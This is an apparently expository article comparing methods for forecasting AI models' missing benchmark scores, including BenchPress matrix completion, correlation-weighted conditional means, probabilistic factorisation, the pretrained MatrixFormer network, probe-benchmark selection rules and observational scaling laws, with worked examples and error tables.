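Using plain averages in the offsets can make forecasts for frontier models too low. Suppose only three models, all of them frontier models, have taken a new benchmark. The middle one will have a standardised score near 0, the same as a mediocre model on a benchmark that every model has taken. This lowers the frontier model's average and therefore its forecasts on other benchmarks, unless the correction makes up for it. The single-scale method is less affected because it estimates capability and difficulty together. The problem matters for BenchPress because newer and older models often take different benchmarks.

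### Weighting scores by their correlations

Another approach is to predict the target directly from its correlations with the benchmarks that the model has taken. Smola treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve for several variables at once. The best guess for a missing score is then its conditional mean, the average score on the target among models with the same known scores:

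ẑ = cᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹z

Here z lists the model's known standardised scores, K is the table of correlations between the benchmarks it has taken, c lists those benchmarks' correlations with the target benchmark, and ẑ is the predicted standardised score. λ is 0.01 and keeps the calculation stable when two benchmarks are nearly identical. The part in front of z is a list of weights, one for each known score, so the formula is a linear regression with weights calculated from correlations.

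Suppose the correlation between A and B is 0.8, and their correlations with the target are 0.6 and 0.7. The formula gives a weight of 0.12 to A and 0.60 to B. A's weight is small because the score on B already contains most of the information A could add. The new model was 1.39 standard deviations above average on A and 1.41 on B, so it is predicted to be 0.12 × 1.39 + 0.60 × 1.41, or about 1.01, standard deviations above average on the target. On the logit scale of the earlier example, that corresponds to a score of 18%, though Smola usually works with raw scores.

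That is well below the 29% that the other two methods give without a correction. Those methods assume that a model 1.40 standard deviations above average on A and B will be equally far above average on the target. Smola's formula moves the forecast towards the average when the known benchmarks don't predict the target perfectly. If all three correlations were 1, it would also give 29%.

The correlations also give an estimate of the error. A and B together explain 49% of the variance in the target, so the typical error is 0.71 standard deviations. In the example, one typical error in each direction gives a range from 7% to 40%. This calculation treats the correlations as exact. Smola warns that it can overstate the accuracy when the correlations are poorly estimated.

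Smola's method needs only means, standard deviations and correlations. The means and standard deviations convert scores to the standardised scale and back, and the correlations determine the weights. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and Smola found in tests that on most benchmarks they do not. With the true correlations and no λ, the formula has the smallest expected squared error of any linear prediction, whatever the distribution.

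The simplest way to use an incomplete table is to calculate each correlation from the models that have taken both benchmarks. These correlations can contradict each other because each one comes from a different group of models. For example, if benchmark B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, but an estimate from five other models could easily be lower. The alternative is expectation maximisation. It starts with a guess at the means and correlations, uses them to estimate the missing scores, and then recalculates the means and correlations, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates. It repeats these steps until the values barely change.

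The drawback of this approach is the number of correlations it has to estimate. A table with 133 benchmarks has 8,778 of them, and BenchPress's filtered May table has only 2,604 scores to estimate them from. The approach is better suited to tables such as Smola's MMLU data, which cover thousands of models and have no gaps.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried a simpler method. They fitted a separate straight line from each of several benchmarks to the target and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to lines that fitted well. But each line required at least five models with scores on both benchmarks, so some cells in the score table stayed blank. They chose alternating least squares partly because it fills every cell.

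### Sampling many completed tables

BenchPress's correction is a single best fit, although many other values of u and v may explain the known scores almost as well. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, used a method called probabilistic matrix factorisation to take these alternatives into account. Their table had 108 models that handle both images and text, and 176 sets of tasks. The method makes three assumptions:

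yᵢⱼ ~ Normal(uᵢ·vⱼ, s²)

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, I)

vⱼ ~ Normal(0, I)

The symbol ~ means "is a random draw from". The first line means that the normalised score yᵢⱼ equals uᵢ·vⱼ plus random noise with variance s². The other two lines are the assumption, made before looking at any scores, that each number in u and v comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

These assumptions are closely related to BenchPress's penalty, because the single most probable u and v under them minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large values, with λ equal to s². A λ of 0.1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32.

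Zhao and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample many possible values of u and v, rather than search for the most probable ones. The program moves through the possible values in small steps, visiting values more often the more probable they are given the known scores. The first 500 steps tune the program and are discarded. The values of u and v at each of the next 100 steps are kept and used to produce a complete table of scores. The prediction for a missing score is its average across the 100 tables, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

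The uncertainty can help an evaluator decide which tests to run next and which can wait. Zhao and colleagues rank the missing scores by uncertainty, fill in the most uncertain ones with real results, and repeat the calculation.

The method predicts poorly for models with very few scores, because the starting assumption pulls their numbers towards 0 and leaves their predictions close to the average. When less than about 10% of the table was known, the method could be worse than using averages. BenchPress's August table was 4.3% full before filtering.

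To help with sparse tables, Zhao and colleagues estimated the centre and spread of the starting bell curves from the table, so that the estimates for a model with few scores move towards those for the typical model rather than towards 0. They also combined several measures of performance on the same task, such as accuracy and precision, by assuming that each is a linear function of uᵢ·vⱼ.

The third change was to add facts about the models and the tasks. A model's numbers become uᵢ plus contributions from its size, its family and the component that processes images. Two models with the same image component then start with similar numbers, even if one has hardly any scores. The facts about models helped considerably more than the facts about tasks.

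### A network trained on artificial tables

The methods described so far fit their parameters to the table they complete. MatrixFormer is a neural network that was trained beforehand, on other tables, to fill in missing values. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained it on more than a million artificial tables. They had generated the tables themselves, so they knew every value. They hid some of the values and trained the network to give higher probability to the true ones.

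The artificial tables contain anywhere from a few patterns to dozens, with strengths that fall off slowly or steeply. In the main phase of training, between 5% and 75% of the values are missing, sometimes at random and sometimes depending on the values themselves. Training on the second kind of gap is useful for benchmark tables, because developers are less likely to publish weak results. Many of the training tables also have some rows or columns with very few values.

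MatrixFormer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 78 million parameters. Where a language model processes words or parts of words, MatrixFormer processes the cells of the table. It completes a table as follows:

1. It turns each known score into a list of 768 numbers, and gives every missing cell the same learned placeholder. It also adds extra cells along the edges to collect information about each row and column.
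2. Each cell takes in information from the other cells in its row, which contain the same model's scores on other benchmarks.
3. Each cell takes in information from the other cells in its column, which contain other models' scores on the same benchmark.
4. A further layer processes each cell separately. The network goes through steps 2 to 4 eight times, with different learned weights each time.
5. For each missing cell, the network divides the possible values into 5,000 narrow ranges and gives a probability for each. The mean of this distribution is the prediction.

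To predict a new model's scores, Saha and colleagues add a row with its known scores below the rows for older models and run the network once. They don't need to retrain it, choose a rank or estimate correlations. In their tests, the network's errors were lower than those of Smola's formula on two sparse benchmark tables but not on the complete MMLU table.

The network seems to have learned something similar to factorisation. Saha and colleagues generated noiseless tables from known factors, hid 60% of the values, and tried to recover the factors from the extra cells for the rows. When the number of factors was small relative to the table, a linear formula recovered them almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.99. With four times as many factors in a table of the same size, R-squared fell to 0.86.

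Users cannot inspect a difficulty or a correlation to see why MatrixFormer made a particular prediction. The distributions also need more testing before anyone uses them as prediction intervals, and Saha and colleagues list that testing as future work.

### What each method needs

All five methods can fill gaps in a well-covered score table. They differ more when a model or a benchmark is new. The last two columns of the table give the mathematical minimum, assuming the rest of the score table is well covered.

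| Method | Main assumption | Scores needed for a new model | Scores needed for a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale | One capability and an S-shaped curve explain a model's scores | One, not too close to 0% or 100% | Two, from models of different capability |
| BenchPress | Averages and two patterns explain scores on the logit scale | One, but a useful correction needs several | Two different scores |
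| Conditional mean | Correlations between benchmarks also hold for the new model | One | Three, from models that have all taken another known benchmark |
| Probabilistic factorisation | Scores follow a few patterns plus random noise | One, but the forecast stays near the average | One, with the same limitation |
| MatrixFormer | Benchmark tables resemble the artificial training tables | One | A few |

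Forecasters should require more than the minimum number of scores. Epoch AI, for example, requires at least four per model and counts only those between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about capability.

The single-scale method and the conditional mean are the most convenient for a new model with a few scores, because the forecaster can keep the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes or correlations fixed and calculate only the new model's numbers. The other methods use the new model's row together with the rest of the table.

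Forecasting is harder for a new model that is stronger than all the others. The single-scale method, BenchPress and the conditional mean extend the relationships found among weaker models to the new one. So do observational scaling laws, which predict a target from factors in a fixed set of standard benchmarks. The sigmoid keeps a forecast from going above 100%, but its slope may be wrong for the new model.

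A few scores on a new benchmark may not be enough to calculate the missing ones. If three models have taken it and all scored close to 0%, the single-scale method can show that the benchmark is hard, but not how much stronger a model would have to be to reach 50%. The problem for the conditional mean is that three scores can produce a high correlation with another benchmark by chance.

If nobody has run a model on the benchmark, existing scores alone are not enough for a forecast, because an empty column doesn't show whether the benchmark is easy or hard. Probabilistic factorisation that also uses facts about the tasks could still produce a number, but Zhao and colleagues describe models and datasets without any scores as a challenge for their method.

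## How close do predictions come when known scores are hidden?

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores at random in BenchPress's May table, their predictions had a median error of 4.6 points. Predicting each benchmark's average instead gave a median error of about 10 points.

### The main BenchPress test

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of seven score transforms and twelve prediction methods. The transforms included raw percentages, logits and ranks within each benchmark, and the methods ranged from simple averages to matrix completion and a small neural network. For each combination, they hid some of every model's scores and predicted them from the rest. They repeated this 30 times with different scores hidden, producing about 20,000 predictions per combination.

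The paper describes hiding half of each model's scores, but also a three-fold design, which would normally hide a third at a time. Either way, the average model kept between 15 and 21 known scores. To choose settings such as the penalty weight, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also hid some of the remaining scores, so the test scores did not influence the choice.

| Method | Scale | Median absolute error | Median percentage error | Hidden scores predicted |
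|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress (alternating least squares) | Logit | 4.63 | 7.8% | 100% |
| Regression on similar models | Logit | 4.69 | 7.8% | 72% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | Logit | 4.69 | 8.0% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute, a standard completion method | Logit | 5.10 | 8.5% | 100% |
| Benchmark average adjusted for model strength | Raw | 8.19 | 12.6% | 100% |
| Benchmark average | Logit | 10.04 | 15.6% | 100% |

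The differences among the top methods are too small to matter. But BenchPress's method predicts every score, while the two regressions skip scores with too little data, which are probably harder to predict.

The strength-adjusted average raises or lowers a benchmark's average according to how well the model does on other benchmarks. In the paper's formula, it equals BenchPress's prediction without the correction uᵢ·vⱼ. On the logit scale, adding the correction reduced the median percentage error from 11.8% to 7.8%. Part of this gain presumably comes from capturing each model's particular strengths. The correction may also remove some of the bias that plain averages have when models have taken different benchmarks, and the test does not separate the two effects.

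An error of 4.6 points equals about nine of the questions on GPQA Diamond. Some error is unavoidable because the reported scores are inconsistent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that scores can change by 1 to 3 points when the same model retakes a benchmark, and by more than 5 points when the harness changes.

GPT-5.5 was also given the task. For each hidden score, the prompt contained the model's known scores and the results of the five models whose scores correlated most with its own. With the real names of models and benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points, clearly better than BenchPress. With neutral labels instead of names, the error rose to 4.70. Knowing what a benchmark tests may help, but GPT-5.5 may also have remembered some published scores. The 3.50 is therefore weak evidence about how well a language model would forecast unpublished scores.

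Observational scaling laws did worse on this table. They need a set of benchmarks that nearly every model has taken, which BenchPress lacks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the eight most common benchmarks and filled in the missing scores, which gave a median error of 5.94 points. Filling in the whole table first gave 12.17 points.

### Results on other tables

BenchPress's method had a median error of 4.43 points on the filtered August table, the lowest of 329 configurations. The filter does not explain the result on the May table either, since the error there was 4.92 points with no minimum number of scores per model or benchmark. Stricter filters reduced the May error to as little as 3.83 points, although each filter also changes which scores are in the test.

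BenchPress's median error was 2.87 points on the table rebuilt from HELM and 2.89 on the one rebuilt from Every Eval Ever. Both are well below 4.63, but comparing errors across tables can be misleading without their baselines. The HELM scores were easier to predict. Using each benchmark's median score as the prediction gave an error of only 4.12 points there, and BenchPress reduced it by 30%. On Every Eval Ever, the same baseline had an error of 7.00 points, and BenchPress reduced it by 59%. The reduction on the May table was 54%, measured against benchmark averages.

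Zhao and colleagues ran 108 vision-language models on 176 sets of tasks, then hid some of the results and predicted them from the rest. They report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight than a median does. For accuracy scores, the RMSE was 7.3 points on a 100-point scale with 20% of the results hidden, and 15.9 points with 90% hidden.

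If the errors followed a bell curve, an RMSE of 7.3 points would correspond to a median absolute error of about 4.9. That is close to BenchPress's result, even though the models, tasks and method were different.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prediction with running a random tenth of the questions in each set of tasks. For accuracy scores, running a tenth of the questions gave an RMSE of 15.2 points, while predicting from other scores gave 7.4. Combining the two, with more weight on the prediction when it was more certain, gave 6.9. They had already shortened some of the sets to save money, so a tenth of a set may have been very few questions.

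Saha and colleagues measured MatrixFormer's errors in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores, so an error of 0.6 is 12 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points. They removed a tenth of the models at a time, revealed those models' scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks, and predicted the rest. The table compares MatrixFormer with Smola's conditional-mean formula when both used scores from the same 15 benchmarks.

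| Score table | MatrixFormer, RMSE | Conditional mean, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress table (83 models, 49 benchmarks) | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer had the lower error in 123 of 180 combinations of table, selection rule and number of revealed benchmarks. One extreme score accounts for much of its advantage on the merged leaderboards. In one of the ten rounds, a selected benchmark had only two earlier scores, and a new model's score on it was 15 standard deviations above their average. Without that round, the errors were 0.602 and 0.637.

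On the early BenchPress table, the conditional mean did about as badly as predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer did better, but its error of 0.907 standard deviations was still large.

### Why random hiding is an easy test

BenchPress's 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, so errors well above 4.6 points are common, and the median hides them.

Random hiding also leaves similar models in the table. To test how much they help, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's. The errors rose, and the increase was too consistent to be due to chance. Removing all the other models from the same developer had no clear effect, so accuracy seems to depend on having a model with similar scores, whoever made it. A new frontier model may not have one, and checking whether predictions still work in that case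 requires a test ordered by release date.

Another problem is that every hidden score had been published. Scores that are really missing may be different, since developers tend to leave out weak results and evaluators skip expensive benchmarks. If models usually do worse on the benchmarks their developers leave out, predictions based on published scores will be too high for those benchmarks, and hiding published scores cannot reveal this bias. Zhao and colleagues' test avoids the problem because they ran the models themselves and chose at random which results to hide.

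The test also gives more weight to models with many scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores in the May table, so it contributes about five times as many hidden scores as a model with the minimum of 15. It also has far more known scores left to predict from. Predictions for a new model with only five benchmark scores are likely to be less accurate than those in the test, where the average model has at least 15 known scores left.

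### Choosing which benchmarks to run

The few benchmarks that an evaluator runs in order to predict the others are called probe benchmarks. There are about 321 million ways to choose five probes from 133 benchmarks, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos used greedy selection, which adds one at a time:

1. Try each benchmark as the only probe. For every model, keep its score on that benchmark, hide its other scores and predict them.
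2. Keep the benchmark that gives the lowest median error across all models.
3. Try each remaining benchmark together with the probes already chosen, and add the one that lowers the error most.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are enough probes.

Choosing five probes this way requires testing only 655 sets. The five selected were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from many fields), the Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1. With them, the median error was 3.93 points.

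Some of these benchmarks are expensive, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the selection with 25 cheaper ones. They selected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the code-editing test Aider Polyglot, and the competition maths sets MATH-500 and AIME 2026. The median error was 4.55 points. Both selections did clearly better than random ones.

Greedy selection can miss good combinations because it never removes a benchmark it has already chosen. For the cheaper list, Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore tried all 53,130 sets of five. The best set replaced both maths tests, but its error of 4.47 points was only slightly lower than that of the greedy selection. For the full list, they tried every set of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks and found the same five as greedy selection. Greedy selection seems good enough here, and the small differences in error mean that the exact list is not very important.

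The choice of probes also depends on how the evaluator measures error. With median percentage error, the first five probes included AIME 2024 in place of Codeforces, and the first ten included both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles can be very low, which inflates percentage errors.

### Near-duplicates and stand-ins

Smola argues that a probe benchmark is useful only if it helps to predict other benchmarks, so choosing the benchmarks that provide the most information is the wrong goal. He illustrates this with seven benchmarks. Three are near-duplicate chemistry subjects. Two others, X and Y, are only weakly related to chemistry, and a sixth is a slightly noisy average of X and Y. The seventh correlates with none of the others.

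Facility location is a selection rule that looks for good stand-ins. It gives a set of probes A the value

F(A) = Σⱼ max(rᵢⱼ, 0), where i is the probe in A with the highest correlation with benchmark j.

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, and the sum covers all the benchmarks. Each benchmark's contribution depends on its correlation with the probe that tracks it most closely, and a probe contributes 1 because it correlates perfectly with itself. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near a warehouse.

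Smola gives no correlations for this example, so suppose they are 0.95 between chemistry subjects, 0.5 between X and Y, 0.85 between the average and either X or Y, 0.2 between chemistry and X or Y, and 0.23 between chemistry and the average.

| Candidate | Gain in F as the first probe | Gain in F after one chemistry subject | Variance the chemistry subject leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry subject | 3.53 | 0.05 | 10% |
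| X or Y | 2.95 | 1.72 | 96% |
| Average of X and Y | 3.39 | 2.07 | 95% |
| Outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Facility location first selects a chemistry subject, which represents the other two chemistry subjects. A second chemistry subject would add almost nothing, so it next selects the average, which represents both X and Y. These two probes cover six of the seven benchmarks.

A rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, adds whichever benchmark the chosen probes predict worst. After the chemistry subject, it adds the outlier. Running the outlier removes the most uncertainty about a single benchmark but does not help predict any other.

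Mutual information measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the remaining ones. A rule that maximises it first picks the benchmark that all the others together predict best. In Smola's example, this is the average, because the other benchmarks explain about 96% of its variance and only about 93% of a chemistry subject's. The rule's third choice is a second chemistry subject, which is nearly redundant. The rule picks it because the third chemistry subject predicts it well, but a benchmark that is easy to predict doesn't necessarily predict others well.

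Both information rules also measure uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Halving a tiny error therefore counts as much as halving a large one, although halving the large one reduces the total squared error much more. Smola's other coverage rule, explained variance, uses squared error directly by adding up the share of each benchmark's variance that the probes together explain. If the correlations were exact, the set of probes with the highest total would also have the highest R-squared on the remaining benchmarks.

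The same problem appears with real scores. On the merged leaderboards, the mutual-information rule usually started with Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Judging from the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explained 95% of its variance, but Arena-Hard-Auto alone predicted them with an R-squared of only 0.17. The explained-variance rule usually started with MMLU's astronomy subject, which reached 0.53.

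### The comparison on eleven tables

Smola compared the rules on eleven score tables. For each table, he chose the probes using nine-tenths of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, with 50 different splits. The average R-squared with five probes on his four main tables was:

| Score table | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random probes |
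|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress table | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

The eleven tables, tested with three, five or ten probes, gave 32 comparisons. Facility location did significantly better than mutual information in 15 of them, entropy in 15 and random probes in 16, and never did significantly worse than any of the three. Explained variance did significantly better than facility location in six comparisons, but by at most 0.005. Some of the tables overlap, so the 32 comparisons are not independent.

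Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of the paper because it beat entropy when there were few probes. He later found that this result depended on entropy's first choice, where the options were exactly tied and rounding errors broke the tie.

The rule for choosing evaluations often matters less than the table of scores it is applied to. On MMLU, five random subjects give an R-squared of 0.89, because almost any five capture the few patterns in the scores. On the early BenchPress table, where correlations were poorly estimated, no rule did significantly better than random choice.

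Accounting for the number of questions in each subject can matter more than the rule used to choose subjects. MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With a limit of 1% of all the questions, facility location reached an R-squared of 0.84 when Smola divided each subject's gain by its number of questions. When he ignored the number of questions until he reached the limit, it reached only 0.37, well below the 0.71 for random choice.

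The evaluator also has to decide in advance which benchmarks to cover. When Smola chose probes without using a group of benchmarks, such as one type of text-embedding task, they predicted scores on that group no better than randomly chosen probes did.

Zhao and colleagues tested their rule of filling in the most uncertain cells first, choosing individual cells instead of whole benchmarks. Starting from 20% of the results, this reduced errors faster than adding cells at random. Like the entropy rule, it selects whatever is hardest to predict. Entropy also beat random choice on some of Smola's tables, so the two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their rule with one that selects stand-ins.

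### Problems with the 3.93-point figure

Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each probe score as a prediction with zero error. This keeps the set of scores the same as they add probes, but it lowers the median error. For example, if five predictions have errors of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 points, the median is 4. Adding two probe scores with errors of 0 lowers it to 3, although no prediction has improved.

With 84 models and five probes, at most 420 of the 2,604 scores (16%) can be probe scores. If there are 420, the median of all the errors, 3.93 points, would be the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict, so the median error on those scores would be higher.

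The figure is also not directly comparable with the 4.63 points in the main test, which hid scores from every model at once rather than from only one. But many models in the table have not taken all five probes. An evaluator could run all five on a new model, which should improve the prediction.

A more serious problem is that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes for their low error on the same scores they then used to measure the error. Some probes may have had low error partly by chance, and would then predict a new model's scores less accurately. They acknowledge this and recommend repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

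Smola's results suggest that the effect can be large on a sparse table. The five probes chosen by explained variance would have had an R-squared of 0.76 if the correlations estimated from the early BenchPress table had been exact. On models not used to choose the probes, the R-squared was −0.085, slightly worse than predicting the average. On MMLU, with thousands of models and no missing scores, the expected and actual values were both 0.92.

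Smola's result does not show that BenchPress's five probes would fail on new models, because the early BenchPress table had only 49 benchmarks and he used a different prediction method and a measure that penalises large misses heavily. To test the probes on new models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos would have to choose them using some of the models and measure the median error on the others, excluding the probe scores.

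## Can the scores of older models predict a newer and stronger one?

When researchers hide scores at random, a method can use GPT-5.5's results to predict those of a model from 2024. But a forecaster predicting the scores of a newly released model has only older models to learn from, and the new one may be stronger than all of them.

Interpolation estimates a value inside the range of the known data, and extrapolation estimates one outside it. Suppose three older models have capabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a single scale, and score 2%, 3% and 5% on a hard benchmark. Fitting the S-shaped curve to these scores gives 3.9% for a model with a capability of 0.75 and 47% for one with a capability of 4. Noise in reported scores can easily exceed one percentage point. If the third model had scored 4% instead of 5%, the interpolated forecast would fall only to 3.4%, but the extrapolated one would fall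 to 27%.

Predicting a frontier model's scores often requires extrapolating from weaker models, especially on the hardest benchmarks, where older models' scores cluster near zero. The new model can also be of a different kind from the older ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved much more in some domains than in others, so relationships among older models' scores did not necessarily hold for them.

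### BenchPress's test by release date

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 in January to GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to the 23 to 59 models with earlier release dates. They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, predicted the rest, and repeated this with ten random selections. They set the period and the requirement of more than 20 scores per model before they looked at any errors.

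The median error across the 27 models was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, the known scores again count as predictions with zero error, and many of these models have few other scores.

Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores. Revealing ten leaves 11 to predict, so the sorted list of 21 errors starts with ten zeros. The median is the 11th value, so Grok 3 Beta's median error of 0.5 points is the error of the best prediction, not a typical one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten zeros make much less difference, and its median error was 5.7 points. With one score revealed, the two models had nearly the same median error (9.2 and 9.1 points).

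Grouping the models by their number of scores shows the same effect. Each entry is the median of the models' errors, in points.

| Scores available for the model | Models | One known score | Five known scores | Ten known scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 28 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 to 39 | 7 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 40 to 79 | 10 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bottom row is the best guide for a forecaster, although the zeros still lower its last entry somewhat. A forecaster can realistically expect an error of about 6 points with five known scores and a little over 4 with ten.

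The test also includes small, cheap models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. Stronger models were already available when these came out, so predicting their scores is closer to interpolation. Three releases that were near the frontier have more than 60 scores each: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With five known scores for each model, BenchPress's errors were 5.3, 4.7 and 7.0 points, respectively. These results are encouraging, but three models are a small sample. The test also leaves out any hidden score that BenchPress did not predict, which presumably includes scores on benchmarks that no older model had taken.

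BenchPress predicts new models' scores more accurately when it is fitted to more recent models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted all 84 models in the table by release date and divided them into thirds. They predicted scores for the newest third from three known scores per model, fitting BenchPress to either the oldest or the middle third. The errors were lower with the middle third, and a difference this consistent would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. Models from the middle third are closer in strength to the newest ones and have probably taken more of the same benchmarks. Keeping the table up to date should therefore improve forecasts for the next release.

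### Predicting from a sample of questions

A harsher test comes from a related problem, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls this problem "query-efficient evaluation" and calls filling in a table like BenchPress's "score completion". Both kinds of estimate rely on the results of earlier models, so they can fail when a new model is unlike the earlier ones.

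Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they had results on every question for at least 84 models. They treated some models as old, with all their results known, and the others as new, with results on only 50 questions. They used each method to estimate the new models' scores on the full benchmark, and measured error as the average distance between the estimated and true scores.

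In the interpolation test, the old models were a random three-quarters of all the models. In the extrapolation test, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones were the strongest 30%. The table shows the errors of five of the methods, in points.

| Method | Models split at random | New models stronger than all old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
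| Matrix completion with principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The plain average doesn't use the older models, so it does about equally well in both tests. Regression was among the best methods for similar models and among the worst for stronger ones. Going from 50 to 200 questions reduced the plain average's error from 4.6 to 2.0 points, but the regression's only from 13.6 to 11.1.

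A simplified version of the regression shows why this happens. Suppose the old models' true scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 8 points. A sample of 50 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a high sample score is partly luck. The best linear prediction for these models is 40 plus 0.57 times the difference between the sample score and 40. If a model with a true score of 45% gets 52% on the sample, the formula predicts 47%, which is closer to the true score. But if a new model with a true score of 80% gets 80% on the sample, the formula predicts 63%. It subtracts 17 points as if they were luck because no old model was that strong.

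A regression that gives each question its own weight has a further problem. If every old model failed a question, the data contain no information about what a correct answer implies, so the question gets no weight. Yet a stronger model is most likely to differ from the old ones on these questions.

Smola's conditional mean also pulls forecasts towards the average of the older models, so it should have a similar bias. BenchPress and the single-scale method are less prone to this bias because they estimate the new model's overall strength without pulling it strongly towards the average. The error of item response theory, on which Ho and colleagues modelled the single-scale method, rose only from 3.5 to 5.1 points, which fits this explanation.

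AIPW did better than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the extrapolation test. It uses the old models' results to predict whether the new model will get each question right, and then uses those predictions only to check whether the sample was unusually hard or easy. With n sampled questions out of N, the estimate is

sample score + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample).

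Suppose a new model is tested on 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% right. If the predictions average 50% on the sample and 55% on the other questions, the sample was probably harder. The estimate is 60 + 0.95 × 5, or about 65%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount on every question, that error cancels out. Even so, AIPW reduced the plain average's error by only 13% for stronger models, compared with 30% for similar ones.

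Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the old ones, based on how often they got the same questions right and wrong beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For almost every method except the plain average, prediction errors tended to be larger for less similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the same pattern in score tables when they removed the models most similar to the one being predicted.

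These results do not give an error rate for BenchPress. The extrapolation test leaves out the fifth of the models that fall between the old and new groups, so it is probably harder than predicting a new release, which usually has a close predecessor. But score completion has no fallback like the plain average, because the new model has not answered any questions from the target benchmark.

For a question-and-answer benchmark that is cheap to run, it may be better to run a small sample than to predict the score from other benchmarks. Fifty random questions gave an average error of 4.6 points even for the strongest models, while BenchPress had a median error of 4.8 points using scores from five whole benchmarks. The two figures come from different benchmarks, and one is an average while the other is a median. But the median error is usually smaller than the average, which favours BenchPress,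 as do the zeros.

### Fitting on weak models and testing on strong ones

Observational scaling laws are designed for extrapolation. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its size or training compute, and estimating one usually means training a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 models that were already public. The method has three steps:

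1. Use principal component analysis to summarise each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks in a few capability numbers.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the target score from these numbers, using the weaker models.
3. Calculate the capability numbers of a stronger model, read its predicted score off the curve, and compare it with the true score.

Predicting stronger models' scores from weaker models' scores tests extrapolation directly. Ruan and colleagues did this for abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models are large enough. They found that several of these abilities follow a smooth curve that they could predict from small models. They also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks from the models' scores on simpler benchmarks.

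The method can also start from training compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Once forecasters know a family's efficiency, they can use the compute planned for its next model to predict that model's capability numbers, and from those its scores. But this requires test results from several models in the family, and the forecast would be too low if the next model were trained with a better method.

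On BenchPress's table, observational scaling laws had a median error of 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. Their error was higher partly because the table is missing so many scores. The tables Ruan and colleagues released are missing less than 5% of their scores. Observational scaling laws also summarise a model only by its scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, whereas BenchPress uses every score the model has.

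That comparison hid scores at random, so it tested interpolation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that observational scaling laws are better suited to predicting a stronger model when the table contains no model of similar strength, though they did not compare the two methods on that problem. Their concession is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from models released by early 2024, and the largest agent test in the original work on observational scaling laws covered 22 models and two benchmarks.

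### When the older benchmarks are too easy

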